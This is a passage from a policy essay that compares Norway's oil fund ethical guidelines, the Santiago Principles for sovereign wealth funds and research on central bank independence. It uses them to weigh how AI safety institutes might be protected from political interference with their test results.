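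The suspension was made through the mandate, where the Council had almost no protection. In *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), a press release of November 7, the Norwegian Ministry of Finance recalled that a unanimous Storting had given the fund two equally important ethical objectives: to earn returns for present and future generations, and to avoid companies that contribute to serious violations. But the aim of high returns is in the Fund Act, while the rules on companies were in guidelines that the ministry could replace in a day. The second objective, which had weaker legal backing, gave way when the two conflicted.

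A law might have made less difference than this suggests, because the majority that voted on November 4 could have amended an act as well. It would have had trouble doing so in 15 days, though, and the parties might have settled on a narrower change in the meantime. For instance, they could have suspended advice on the few largest companies and let the Council keep advising on cases of mining pollution and forced labour.

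Because Norges Bank could reject the Council's advice, the suspension should have been unnecessary. If the Council had advised selling Microsoft, the bank could have kept the shares and pressed the company to change. But it would have had to publish that decision alongside a detailed account of Microsoft's part in a war, and it could not easily have cited financial reasons because the framework kept ethical assessments separate from financial considerations. Publication gave the Council much of its influence but also made its advice hard to reject quietly. An AI safety institute that publishes its findings could expect similar trouble once a finding threatens something the government values more.

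Time inconsistency explains much of this. A promise to judge companies without regard to cost is easy to make and keep while the companies are small, but much less attractive when a tenth of the fund may be at stake. The government instead said that circumstances had changed, citing the most serious security situation since the Second World War and the blurring of military and civilian technology. Both are real, but neither was new in the autumn of 2025. In June the government had thought a review premature, and according to Asheim, Stoltenberg had repeatedly assured the Storting that the guidelines worked well. The main change by October was the prospect of having to sell the technology shares.

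### The Gjedrem committee

Svein Gjedrem, who led the 2017 commission on moving the fund, also chaired the committee that assessed its ethical framework. The nine-member committee delivered its report, *Responsible Financial Management* (NOU 2026: 11), on October 15, 2026. The Norwegian government's page on the committee, *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026), links to an unofficial English translation of the first chapter.

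The committee wants the Council to keep investigating companies and assessing the risk of serious breaches, but to stop recommending what the fund should do about them. Norges Bank would decide that instead. As a general rule, it would first try to influence the company, and it could exclude the company if that failed. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), from the business school where one of the members teaches, adds that the names of excluded companies and the reasons for their exclusion would remain public. The bank would also rehearse for conflicts that turn into wars, so that it could react faster than it did over Gaza.

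Two of the proposals would loosen the rules themselves. The first would let the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons if they are based in the United States, Britain or France, the allied countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. In 2021, by contrast, the Storting backed extending the weapons rule to delivery systems such as submarines. The second would let financial concerns outweigh ethical ones in some cases, according to *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026). The committee reasons that extensive exclusions could limit the fund's choice of investments and weaken its long-term return.

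Most of the public anger was about nuclear weapons. A Green member of the Storting called the idea "completely crazy", and the Socialist Left, the Liberals and the Reds also criticised it, the state broadcaster reported in *Kraftige reaksjoner på oljefond-råd* (Wergeland and Lydersen, 2026). The Red Cross called it a life-threatening signal, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026). Criticism also came from inside Labour, where Raymond Johansen, a former party secretary, said that anyone who saw nuclear weapons as an investment opportunity had not understood the risk they pose.

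Stoltenberg replied that it was a paradox for Norway to depend on NATO's nuclear weapons while its fund cannot invest in the companies that make them. The Progress Party agreed, and noted that Norway buys defence equipment from British, French and American companies that the fund must also avoid. Bergstø had answered a version of this argument in the 2025 debate, saying that buying equipment a country needs is very different from investing in nuclear weapons. Each position is consistent, but they differ on whether owning a share amounts to approval.

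The clause on financial concerns matters more for the Council's independence than the nuclear clause. The Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance told Tveitdal that the financial clause would weaken the fund's climate requirements in practice, and a bank that dislikes selling could use it as an excuse. But the clause would also let Norges Bank reject very expensive advice and be honest about why. If the bank could have kept its Microsoft shares in 2025 by citing the cost of selling them, the government would have had less need to silence the Council on every other company.

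Much would then depend on what the bank has to publish. A duty to explain exclusions does not by itself cover companies that the Council finds guilty of serious breaches but the bank keeps. Under the old guidelines, the public could read the Council's case against such a company and judge the bank's choice. If the public could no longer read it, the Council could lose most of its influence even though its investigations were as independent as before.

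Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said the report would go out for consultation before the government formed an opinion and made a proposal, Norway's News in English reported. The government seems not to have announced a decision by early December 2026. Stoltenberg had earlier told the Norwegian Confederation of Trade Unions (LO) that the framework from 2027 would build on United Nations and OECD standards for responsible business (LO, 2026). This would be another departure from 2021, when the ministry decided that the guidelines should be independent and not derive their threshold from such standards.

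Labour needs the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget, and both oppose the nuclear proposal. The Conservatives called the report "a good starting point", so Labour could again get a majority with the parties on the right, though this would somewhat strain relations with its allies. Labour could also postpone the decision, which would leave the interim guidelines in force and let Norges Bank keep the technology shares without having to explain why.

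## Do the Santiago Principles stop governments from interfering with their funds?

The Santiago Principles are 24 voluntary rules of good practice for sovereign wealth funds, which 26 countries negotiated in 2008. Most of them call for a government to disclose how it controls its fund, and few call for it to give up any control. Norway was one of the 26 countries. When its finance ministry replaced the fund's ethical guidelines in 2025, it published the new ones, so the principles gave nobody grounds to object.

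### A document to reassure foreign governments

The principles grew out of two contested deals in the United States. In 2005 and 2006 a Chinese state oil company bid for the American company Unocal, and Dubai Ports World bought a British firm that held contracts to manage American ports. After an outcry in Congress, the Chinese company dropped its bid and Dubai Ports World sold the contracts. Neither buyer was a sovereign wealth fund, but the US Treasury feared that Congress would turn against the funds next. *The origin of Santiago Principles*, a history by the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF), recounts these events using interviews with people who took part.

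The Treasury asked two established funds, Singapore's GIC and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, to help it write a statement of good practice, and they produced nine principles. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) then brought together the wider group of countries, which expanded the nine principles to 24 at meetings in Washington, Singapore and Santiago.

Disclosure was the hardest issue to negotiate. Kuwaiti law forbids the staff of the country's fund to reveal its investments without written permission from the finance minister, so Kuwait insisted that domestic law should prevail over the principles, and the other countries agreed. One of the Kuwaiti negotiators later called the principles "more of a comfort document for recipient countries", meaning the countries where the funds invest.

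In *Understanding the Santiago Principles*, Das argues that critics underrate the principles. He worked on them at the IMF and now advises the Forum. He says they serve citizens and parliaments at home as well as governments abroad, and that they rest on a bargain of "standards for access", in which funds accept common standards and host countries let them invest.

### What the principles ask for

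The full text of the International Working Group of Sovereign Wealth Funds' *Santiago Principles* includes a commentary on each principle. The commentaries relevant to political interference leave much to the government's discretion.

| Principle | What it asks for | What the government may still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1: legal basis | A sound legal framework, with the fund's links to other state bodies made public | Whether the fund is a separate legal body, a company or just a pool of assets |
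| 6 and 7: division of roles | Clear roles for owner, governing body and managers; appointments by defined procedures | The fund's objectives, and who sits on the governing body |
| 9: operational independence | Managers who carry out the strategy without political interference in particular investments | The broad policy aims |
| 16: disclosure of independence | A public account of how the managers are independent of the owner | How much independence to give them |
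| 19: investment decisions | The best return for the risk; any other motives set out in the investment policy and published | Which other motives to add |

Principle 9 is the strongest, because under it governments should not intervene in decisions about particular investments. The reason given in the commentary is to give recipient countries confidence. According to a footnote, some or all of the principles may not be relevant to a fund's domestic assets, but a government in trouble is most likely to want the money invested at home.

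The Forum, which the funds founded in Kuwait in April 2009, looks after the principles. Its full members publish self-assessments describing how they apply each principle. IFSWF's *Self-Assessment FAQs* explain that the secretariat asks for a new self-assessment every three years and checks that it is complete, but does not score it. Nobody outside the Forum oversees the process, though some funds have a third party audit their answers. According to IFSWF's *Sovereign Wealth Funds Reach Disclosure Milestone*, all 34 full members, including Libya's fund, had published a self-assessment by January 2020.

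That does provide more information. The Forum can also refuse applicants, because its application has included a self-assessment since 2014. But a fund that candidly reported heavy political control would still have completed its self-assessment properly. According to its finance ministry, Norway left the Forum in 2016 because the organisation had not made enough progress in putting the principles into practice.

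### What the scoreboards measure

Edwin Truman, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, began scoring the funds in 2007, before the principles existed. In *A Conversation with Ted Truman*, Kalter and Schena describe a scoreboard of 33 items on structure, governance, transparency and accountability. Truman's chapter in the Forum's history gives the average scores, in per cent, of the 33 funds he had followed from the start.

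| | 2007 | 2009 | 2012 | 2015 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 33 funds | 51 | 58 | 59 | 67 | +16 |
| 22 Forum members | 56 | 63 | 64 | 74 | +18 |
| 11 non-members | 41 | 48 | 48 | 54 | +13 |

The members score much higher, but they were already 15 points ahead in 2007, two years before the Forum existed. Both groups then gained seven points by 2009. The best sign that the Forum may have made a difference is that members gained five points more than non-members over the whole period, with nearly all of that extra gain coming after 2012. Truman notes that the Forum was promoting self-assessment more actively in those years.

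He also tested three possible explanations for the 2015 scores. Pressure from inside the country had the strongest effect, forum membership had a significant positive effect, and pressure from abroad had a weak one. Much of the variation remained unexplained. The statistical association with membership can't rule out that funds already becoming more open were the ones that chose to join.

Some individual scores rose sharply. Nigeria's fund went from 18% to 76% around the time it joined, and Angola's from 15% to 67% between 2012 and 2015. The president's son chaired Angola's fund for most of that rise, and the next president dismissed him in 2018. A fund can evidently score much higher while remaining very close to the ruling family, because most of the items measure what a fund discloses or which rules it has, not whether politicians interfere with it.

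Maire, Mazarei and Truman updated and expanded the scoreboard for a fifth edition in *Sovereign wealth funds are growing more slowly, and governance issues remain*. A newer scoreboard, from the consultancy Global SWF (2026), covers 200 sovereign wealth and public pension funds. It scores each fund on 25 yes-or-no questions about governance, sustainability and resilience, using public information. The average score in July 2026 was 60%, slightly higher than the year before, though the governance part had not improved.

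Nine funds got full marks. They included Norway's fund, eight months after the ministry had suspended the fund's ethical guidelines, and Australia's Future Fund, whose mandate ministers had rewritten in 2024. Neither event necessarily deserved a lower mark, but the score does not show whether a government has recently changed a fund's task. The consultancy also sells services to such investors and shows them their preliminary scores. In 2025 it gave them five weeks to comment, according to Global SWF's *2025 GSR Scoreboard "perfect scorers" announced as consultation period concludes* (2025). This helps to correct errors, but it also shows funds which criteria they still have to meet.

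### Funds with politicians in charge

The best-known evidence on interference itself comes from *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013), which covers 2,662 deals by 29 funds between 1984 and 2007. It concentrates on takeovers, private investments and large negotiated stakes rather than ordinary share purchases on the stock market, because political motives should be easiest to see in such deals. Norway's fund is not in the sample because it avoided them.

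Funds with politicians involved in their management made 45% of their deals at home, compared with 31% for the rest. Funds that relied mainly on outside managers made 8% of their deals at home. With deals weighted by size and the use of outside managers controlled for, funds with politicians involved were 41 percentage points more likely to invest at home.

Share prices suggest that politicians don't lead funds to good local companies that foreigners overlook, which could have justified investing at home. Funds with politicians involved bought into industries where shares were expensive relative to profits, and over the following year those valuations did about 4 percentage points worse than in other funds' deals. For the 543 deals with market data on the company's own shares, returns over the next six months were 16% lower. A check using companies' profitability instead of share prices found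 no significant difference.

Bernstein and colleagues say they cannot establish that politicians' involvement caused these investment patterns. They knew who ran each fund only as of 2008, but some of the deals were made more than twenty years earlier. Politicians were involved in only seven funds, about a quarter of the total, and four of those were Asian. The preference for domestic deals was also concentrated in funds whose stated purpose included developing the national economy or holding strategic assets. A government that creates a fund to build up local industry may well put ministers on its board, so the mandate could explain both the ministers and the local deals. It would less easily explain the poor timing, which appeared whatever the fund's stated purpose.

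The data also end the year before the principles came out, so the study cannot test them. But it does identify an arrangement that may be costly and that the principles allow. Under the principles, board members should be competent and appointed through a proper procedure, but a finance ministry can itself be the governing body.

### Four governments that wanted something from a fund

Ireland set up its National Pensions Reserve Fund in 2000, with independent commissioners and a law against withdrawals before 2025. During the banking crisis, in 2009, parliament changed the law so that the finance minister could direct the fund to invest in Irish banks, and it eventually put €20.7 billion into two of them. Ireland had helped to negotiate the Santiago Principles only months before that change. The rescue was public, and the fund reported these "directed" investments separately from the ones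 its commissioners chose. This is roughly the openness that Principle 19 recommends, and the footnote on domestic assets would have exempted much of the rest. The decision is defensible because the state badly needed the money, but neither the principles nor the original law delayed it for long.

The Santiago Principles did not protect Malaysia's state investment company, 1MDB, which did not belong to the Forum and so owed it no self-assessment. Prime Minister Najib Razak, who was also finance minister, chaired 1MDB's advisory board, and American prosecutors say that officials and their associates diverted more than $4.5 billion from the company. Malaysia's older fund, Khazanah, joined the Forum in 2014, but membership did not require it to keep the prime minister off its board. Najib was its chairman too. When he lost the 2018 election, Khazanah's whole board offered to resign, and the new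 prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, became chairman.

Interference was much milder in Australia. In November 2024 the government issued a new mandate, in which it told the Future Fund to consider the national priorities of housing, the energy transition and infrastructure when investing. The target for returns stayed the same. Critics feared that ministers would later ask for more. The Future Fund's chairman at the time led the drafting of the Santiago Principles in 2008. The new mandate was consistent with them, because ministers may add non-financial aims if they publish them.

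New Zealand's law applies the same idea more usefully. The finance minister may tell the managers of the country's superannuation fund what the government expects, but must do so in writing and make the direction public. The managers must take it into account, and it may not conflict with their duty to invest on a prudent, commercial basis. In 2009 the minister used this power to ask them to look for more opportunities to invest in New Zealand. Anyone could read the request and later compare it with what the fund bought. A minister can still make a request by telephone, but the managers can ask for it in writing.

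The rule protected the fund's investments better than its income. The same government stopped paying into the fund in 2009, and payments did not resume until 2017.

### Locks that need other people's consent

The firmest protections for public funds come from domestic laws that give someone else a veto. To change the Canada Pension Plan, whose investment board manages the contributions of most Canadian workers, the federal parliament needs the consent of two-thirds of the provinces, representing two-thirds of the population. That is a higher threshold than for most amendments to Canada's constitution, which require provinces with only half the population. A federal finance minister who wanted the pension money for a favourite project would therefore have to persuade provincial governments from several parties. A province can still leave and run its own plan, as Alberta's government has considered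 doing.

Alaska put its oil fund in the state constitution in 1976. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties must go into the Permanent Fund, and the state may invest the principal but not spend it. Changing these rules takes two-thirds of both houses of the legislature and a majority of voters. The legislature can spend the fund's investment earnings by an ordinary majority, however, and since 2018 it has regularly used them to pay for government. Political disputes moved to these unprotected earnings, so how well such a rule protects a fund depends on whether its drafters correctly predict which part politicians will try to use.

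Neither lock would have suited Ireland in 2009, when the government faced a real emergency and needed cash within months. New Zealand's rule constrains a government much less, since the government can still act at once as long as it does so openly. That makes the rule easier to adopt, but also easier to comply with while ignoring its purpose.

### Could AI safety institutes adopt something similar?

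AI safety institutes already have an organisation that could write such principles. It launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

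The network has since concentrated on testing technique. Its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), covers automated tests of language models. It advises evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they start, to grade every model's answers by the same criteria, and to make sure a model is performing at its best before concluding that it can't do something. It is written mostly for outside evaluators. Its headings run from setting objectives to debugging, and none covers who may stop a test or withhold its result.

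*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute, AISI, summarises a Canadian paper on what evaluators should share. The Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. The same distinction would work for a rule on political interference, because an institute can reveal that officials blocked a report, and on what grounds, without revealing what was in it.

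A self-assessment modeled on the Santiago Principles would be short, and some institutes would find it uncomfortable. The right-hand column is based on what outsiders already know about the American institute.

| Subject | What an institute would disclose | The American entry for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Who created it, who can move or close it, and to whom it reports | An executive decision; part of NIST, with White House officials reported to be co-managing it |
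| Appointments | How the director is chosen and dismissed, and why the last one left | One director out after four days, another after about three months |
| Operational independence | Who may stop a test or a report, and each time they did so | A halt on publishing model reviews from June, with exceptions |
| Other motives | Any aims besides accurate measurement | Representing US interests against foreign regulation |

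The last row would apply to the network itself. NIST said in February 2026 that its institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the group's discussions. A government body can properly do this, and saying so openly would be in line with principle 19. The British institute would have awkward entries too, including a minister's letter changing its task and a research partnership with a company whose models it tests.

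The Forum's three-year review cycle would be too slow for AI safety institutes. The American institute has had three names in three years, so a single review could miss most of what happened to it. New Zealand's rule fits better because it applies each time a minister gives a direction. Under a similar rule, the officials who halted the model reviews in June 2026 would have had to put the instruction in writing and publish it, with any dangerous details removed.

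### Who would care?

The funds accepted the principles because they wanted access to foreign markets, which host governments could refuse. It is hard to say whether the bargain worked. Das points to easier access to markets but says that precise figures on compliance are proprietary, and Truman wrote in 2018 that host countries were tightening their rules on state investors again. The funds still have access. Global SWF counted $53.9 billion of deals by Gulf funds in the first half of 2026, almost half of it in the United States. But they might have had this access without the principles, since few countries turn down that much money.

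AI safety institutes have no equivalent incentive at present. They most need access to models, and the companies that control the best ones are mainly American. Those companies have little reason to ask whether the British institute is independent of its ministers, and the White House showed in the autumn of 2026 that it could interrupt British access regardless of how the institute was governed. In 2008 the United States was the host country that wanted reassurance from Singapore and Abu Dhabi. In AI, the United States has the strongest bargaining position, and its own institute's self-assessment would be among the most embarrassing.

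Governments could create an incentive by agreeing to accept each other's test results. A developer that had passed an evaluation in one country could then skip a similar one elsewhere, so it would want its home institute to be credible abroad. An American administration that hoped to sell American AI to foreign governments might want this too, because a hospital in Germany has little reason to trust a favourable report from a body that officials can silence. The network's work on making evaluations comparable is a necessary first step. But governments would also have to give up some control over what enters their markets, and they may prefer to repeat the tests.

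Domestic pressure may be more promising. It had the strongest effect in Truman's analysis, which he found unsurprising because a country's own citizens have the most reason to care what happens to their money. The legislators in Washington and London who wrote letters about their institutes in 2026 could use a published statement of who may instruct an institute, especially if they could compare it with nine others.

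Two or three of the network's ten members could begin by publishing self-assessments on their own, as 15 funds did in 2014, leaving the others to explain why they had not. The institutes with the least to hide are the most likely to volunteer, so the first assessments would mostly cover governments that least need the scrutiny.

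## What does the record of central bank independence show?

Economists have scored central banks on their independence since the 1980s and compared the scores with inflation, so central banks provide more evidence about political insulation than sovereign wealth funds do. That evidence is weaker than the reputation of independent central banks suggests. Rich countries whose laws gave the central bank more independence have had lower inflation, though economists disagree about whether the laws caused it. In poorer countries, how long governors kept their jobs predicted inflation much better than the law did.

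### Goals and instruments

Economists traditionally distinguish goal independence from instrument independence (Garriga, 2025, *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World*). A bank with goal independence chooses its own objectives, while one with instrument independence decides how to meet objectives that politicians have set. The Bank of England has instrument independence, because the British government sets the inflation target and the bank chooses the interest rate to meet it. The Federal Reserve also has a little goal independence. Congress told it to pursue stable prices and high employment, but the Fed decided that stable prices meant 2% inflation.

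The same distinction between goals and instruments applies to political changes at AI safety institutes. A British minister changed the UK institute's goals in 2025 when he dropped bias and freedom of speech from its task, and politicians normally set central banks' goals too. When American officials told CAISI to stop publishing model reviews in June 2026, they interfered with how it carried out a task it still had, much like a minister asking a central bank to lower interest rates. The usual case for central bank independence is about instruments, so it supports keeping ministers away from an institute's results much more strongly than it supports letting the institute choose its own priorities.

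### Scoring a law

Garriga still uses a method that Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti published in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). They read the central bank laws of up to 72 countries for 1950 to 1989, scored 16 features of each law from 0 to 1, and combined the scores into an index with four components.

| Component | Weight | What earns a high score | Nearest equivalent for an AI safety institute |
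|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 20% | A long term, appointment by someone other than ministers, no dismissal over policy, no second government job | The same rules for its director |
| Policy | 15% | The bank sets monetary policy and has the last word in a dispute | Control over tests and reports |
| Objectives | 15% | Price stability is the main or only aim | Accurate measurement as the main aim |
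| Lending to the government | 50% | A ban or tight limits | None |

For example, a governor's term of more than eight years scores 1, and a term of less than four years scores 0. Norway's current law would score 0.75 for its six-year term and 0.83 for ruling out dismissal over policy disagreements.

The lending component makes up half the index because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with new money, which leads fairly directly to inflation. AI safety institutes have no money to lend, and without this component, the rules about the governor would make up 40% of the index and the other two components 30% each.

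Cukierman and colleagues found that in rich countries, legal limits on central bank lending to the government accounted for the whole link between legal independence and low inflation. The other three components of legal independence made no significant contribution. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly reports that limits on financing the government seem to drive some of the published results. This weakens the case for protecting an AI safety institute mainly by giving its director a long term. Cukierman's study had only 79 observations for rich countries, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, but it offers no evidence that a long legal term achieves much by itself.

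One possible reason is that it is easier to check whether a government has kept to a lending limit than whether a governor has made a decision independently. If a law caps lending at 15% of government revenue, anyone with the accounts can see whether the government has exceeded the cap.

### Counting governors

Argentina's law gave its central bank governor a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or the finance minister changed. Between 1950 and 1989, the average governor lasted about a year. Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often each country replaced its governor. A turnover rate of 0.2 a year means governors stay five years on average. They expected independence to suffer badly at rates above roughly 0.2 to 0.25, because most governments would then outlast the governor and could choose a new one.

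The table shows seven countries in the 1980s. The study reports inflation in logarithms, which are converted here to ordinary percentages.

| Country | Legal independence (0 to 1) | Changes of governor per year | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.1 | 3% |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Turkey | 0.46 | 0.4 | 51% |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.0 | 318% |
| Iceland | 0.34 | 0 | 38% |
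| Japan | 0.18 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Norway | 0.17 | 0.1 | 8% |

Turkey's law gave its central bank almost as much independence as American law gave the Federal Reserve, but Turkey changed its governor four times as often and had ten times the inflation. Across all the countries studied, legal independence and governor turnover were practically unrelated. Even the length of the governor's legal term and the decade together explained only about 7% of the variation in turnover.

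The two measures differ partly because no law covers every dispute, so custom and personality settle the rest. A government can also ignore a clear law, or persuade a governor to resign without formally dismissing anyone. Frequent turnover of governors is a bad sign, but low turnover doesn't prove independence, because an obedient governor may stay for decades. Iceland, for example, didn't change its governor in the 1980s despite high inflation.

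### Independence and inflation

The best-known result comes from Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, whose 1993 study compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. Average inflation was about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. The countries with independent banks did not seem to have slower growth or higher unemployment. Acemoglu, Querubín and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, describe the correlation between independence and low inflation as nearly perfect, but add that several later studies failed to reproduce it with newer data or after allowing for other differences between countries.

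Cukierman and colleagues found a similar but looser link between legal independence and low inflation in rich countries. Their estimate implies that Britain, where inflation averaged 7% in the 1980s, would have had about 4% with West Germany's central bank law. In developing countries, they found no link between inflation and the law, but a strong one between inflation and how often the central bank's governor was replaced. If a developing country with 10% inflation began replacing its governor every two and a half years instead of every five, their estimate would put its inflation at about 17%.

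That calculation treats turnover as the cause of inflation, but governments also dismiss governors because inflation is high. The study found that each increased the other. High turnover in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, and high inflation predicted higher turnover. The effect of turnover on inflation also remained when the researchers used figures from the previous decade to predict current turnover.

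Newer indices cover far more countries. Garriga's scores 192 countries from 1970 to 2023. Her average is lower than in earlier collections because the countries they left out tended to have less independent banks. In her data, legal independence rose about 340 times and fell about 75 times, counting each country and year separately, so governments do take independence back, though much less often than they grant it. Garriga's *Central Bank Independence in the World: A New Dataset*, which describes an earlier version of the index, showed that the link between independence and inflation depends heavily on which countries a researcher includes.

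Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* examines why governments changed their central bank laws, using data on 154 countries from 1972 to 2017. Elections, inflation and earlier reforms all play a part. This complicates comparisons between countries that reformed and those that didn't, because the two groups differed before the reforms.

### Did the laws cause the low inflation?

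Many Germans remembered or had heard about the hyperinflation of the early 1920s and strongly disliked inflation. Germany also had one of the world's most independent central banks. In the 1990s the economist Adam Posen argued that opposition to inflation can produce both an independent central bank and low inflation. His *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) argued that the financial sector's opposition matters most. According to Posen, politicians create an independent central bank and let it control inflation when banks and investors oppose inflation and have political influence, but a law granting independence achieves little where such opposition is weak.

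Alesina later accepted part of this criticism. Commenting on the article by Acemoglu and colleagues, he said many studies, including his own with Summers, had treated central bank laws as if they came from outside politics. In the same discussion, Benjamin Friedman pointed out that countries with more independent banks tend to lose more output when they bring inflation down. If the public trusted these banks more, these countries should lose less output, because people would quickly expect lower inflation and moderate their wage demands.

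One reply to Posen is to compare each country with itself before and after a reform, so that lasting national attitudes cancel out. Acemoglu and colleagues did this for 52 countries between 1972 and 2005. On average, reform was associated with a 9-percentage-point fall in inflation at the sample's average rate of 58%, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Among the 40 countries that changed their laws, the fall was larger and statistically significant.

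This is only a partial reply, because attitudes can change at the same time as laws. In Bolivia, Chile and Greece, inflation began to fall before the central bank became independent. Michael Woodford, another discussant, noted that Britain and Sweden had probably made their most important anti-inflation changes in 1992, years before they passed their new central bank laws.

These laws may still help even if Posen is right about their origin. Cukierman and colleagues open their article with a children's story in which Frog puts cookies on a high shelf so that he and Toad will stop eating them. Toad objects that they can climb the ladder. Frog already wanted to stop before he used the shelf, but the shelf still helps because the climb gives him time to remember why.

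If Posen is right, an AI safety institute's independence may depend on who would object if a government buried a test result. Hospitals, banks and insurers that rely on AI might object, but they are far less organised on AI testing than investors are on inflation. Norway's spending guideline has lasted without a law because most parties wanted to keep it. If nobody with influence wants candid testing, a statute may protect an institute as little as Posen thought it would protect a central bank.

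### Where reform works and where politicians get around it

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that bad policies usually benefit somebody powerful, so a reform may fail if it doesn't remove the reasons for those policies. In their model, a lobby gains from inflation, perhaps because its members get cheap credit, and pays a politician to permit it. The politician charges more if elections, courts or a legislature constrain him, and still more if a reform makes inflation harder to arrange.

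Let s be the strength of the constraints, from 0 to 1, and r the extra difficulty that a reform creates. With simple numbers in place of the model's general terms, the price of each point of inflation is

(10s + r) / (1 − s)

The number of points the lobby buys is 10 minus this price, or zero once the price reaches 10. Suppose r is 0 before the reform and 2 after it.

| Constraints (s) | Price before | Price after | Inflation before | Inflation after |
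|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 3.3 | 6 | 6.7 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 6.7 | 10 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Making a central bank independent achieves the most when politicians face moderate constraints. A politician without constraints continues to sell inflationary policies, at a slightly higher price. A tightly constrained politician was not selling them before the reform, so the reform has nothing to improve.

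Reform may also push the problem elsewhere. If the lobby can buy government contracts as well as inflation, blocking inflation may lead it to buy contracts instead. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the seesaw effect. In their model, the public can even end up worse off, because the new favour does more harm than inflation did.

To test these ideas, they sorted their 52 countries by a seven-point score for constraints on the executive, averaged over 1972 to 2004. Eight countries had weak constraints, 25 medium and 19 strong. They left out Africa and the former socialist countries, where reforms were harder to date or coincided with many other reforms.

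Among the countries that reformed, those with medium constraints saw inflation fall by about 24 percentage points, again measured at the average inflation rate of 58%. A few episodes of extreme inflation pulled that average up, and the median was 8%, so most countries should not expect a fall close to that size. Countries with strong constraints saw no effect. Those with weak constraints mostly saw none either, though some versions of the analysis suggested a fall.

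The countries with medium constraints also increased government spending after reform, by just over 1% of GDP at first and about 5% in the long run. This would fit the seesaw effect, but it was less consistent than the inflation result.

Colombia is their clearest example. In the 1970s President Misael Pastrana, who had come to power in a disputed election, built support by having the central bank give easy credit to favoured firms. In the mid-1990s President Ernesto Samper also needed support, after the public learned that he had taken money from a drug cartel. By then the central bank was independent, so he sought support by raising public wages and military spending instead. The reform still protected the currency, because the bank offset much of the resulting inflation with tighter policy.

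Under pressure from the IMF, Zimbabwe passed a law in 1995 that gave its central bank its own budget and made controlling inflation the bank's only aim. But President Robert Mugabe later used the bank to pay the army and his main supporters, and the country had hyperinflation.

The statistical results are fragile. Alesina found that leaving out Argentina alone made the main effects insignificant in the full sample. When he moved some countries from the medium group to the weak one, the effect appeared in the weak group instead. David Romer, the other commentator, saw a clear fall in inflation after reform in the graphs of only six of the 40 countries: Argentina, Mongolia, Nicaragua, Peru, Turkey and Uruguay.

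All six clear successes were in the medium group, as the theory predicts. But Romer objected to averaging the constraints over three decades, since the relevant constraints are those politicians faced when the reform took place. By then Turkey and Uruguay had held the highest possible score for ten years, and Mongolia for at least three. Half of the successes were therefore in countries with both strong constraints and high inflation, which the average had hidden.

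Romer also used the theory to predict that, of two countries with equally high initial inflation, the one with stronger constraints would benefit more from reform, because its politicians would find the new law harder to ignore. This prediction is more useful for AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States both scored high on constraints in these data, but strong general constraints did not prevent the interference with CAISI in 2026. A law could therefore add protection, and the courts and legislature might enforce it.

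### Pressure without a change in the law

A government can put pressure on central bank officials without changing the law they apply. Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* searches two firms' regular country reports for signs of such pressure at 118 central banks. It records for each quarter whether a report mentioned pressure and whether the bank was resisting or giving in.

Between 2010 and early 2019, 39% of the central banks studied came under political pressure at least once, and in over 90% of cases politicians wanted looser monetary policy. Legal independence was unrelated to pressure overall, though in lower-income countries it was associated with slightly less. Pressure was less common in democracies and in countries with more checks and balances, and nationalist leaders were especially likely to apply it. Inflation was higher where politicians pressured the bank, but it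 showed no such relationship with legal independence.

Binder's method relies on what analysts noticed, so it would miss private pressure that nobody reported. It may also find more pressure in countries where the press is free to write about it. This bias makes her result for democracies more convincing, since it should have made pressure there look more common, not less.

*Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* (Gavin and Manger, 2023) models the conflict between populist leaders and central banks as crisis bargaining. It predicts that populist leaders will often bring an independent bank into line without changing its legal status. A governor who expects to lose a public fight may give way before it starts. Gavin and Manger test the prediction with more than 9,000 analyst reports.

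In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) measures the harm such pressure can do. He searched the daily schedules of American presidents from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Richard Nixon had 160 of them, while Bill Clinton had six in eight years.

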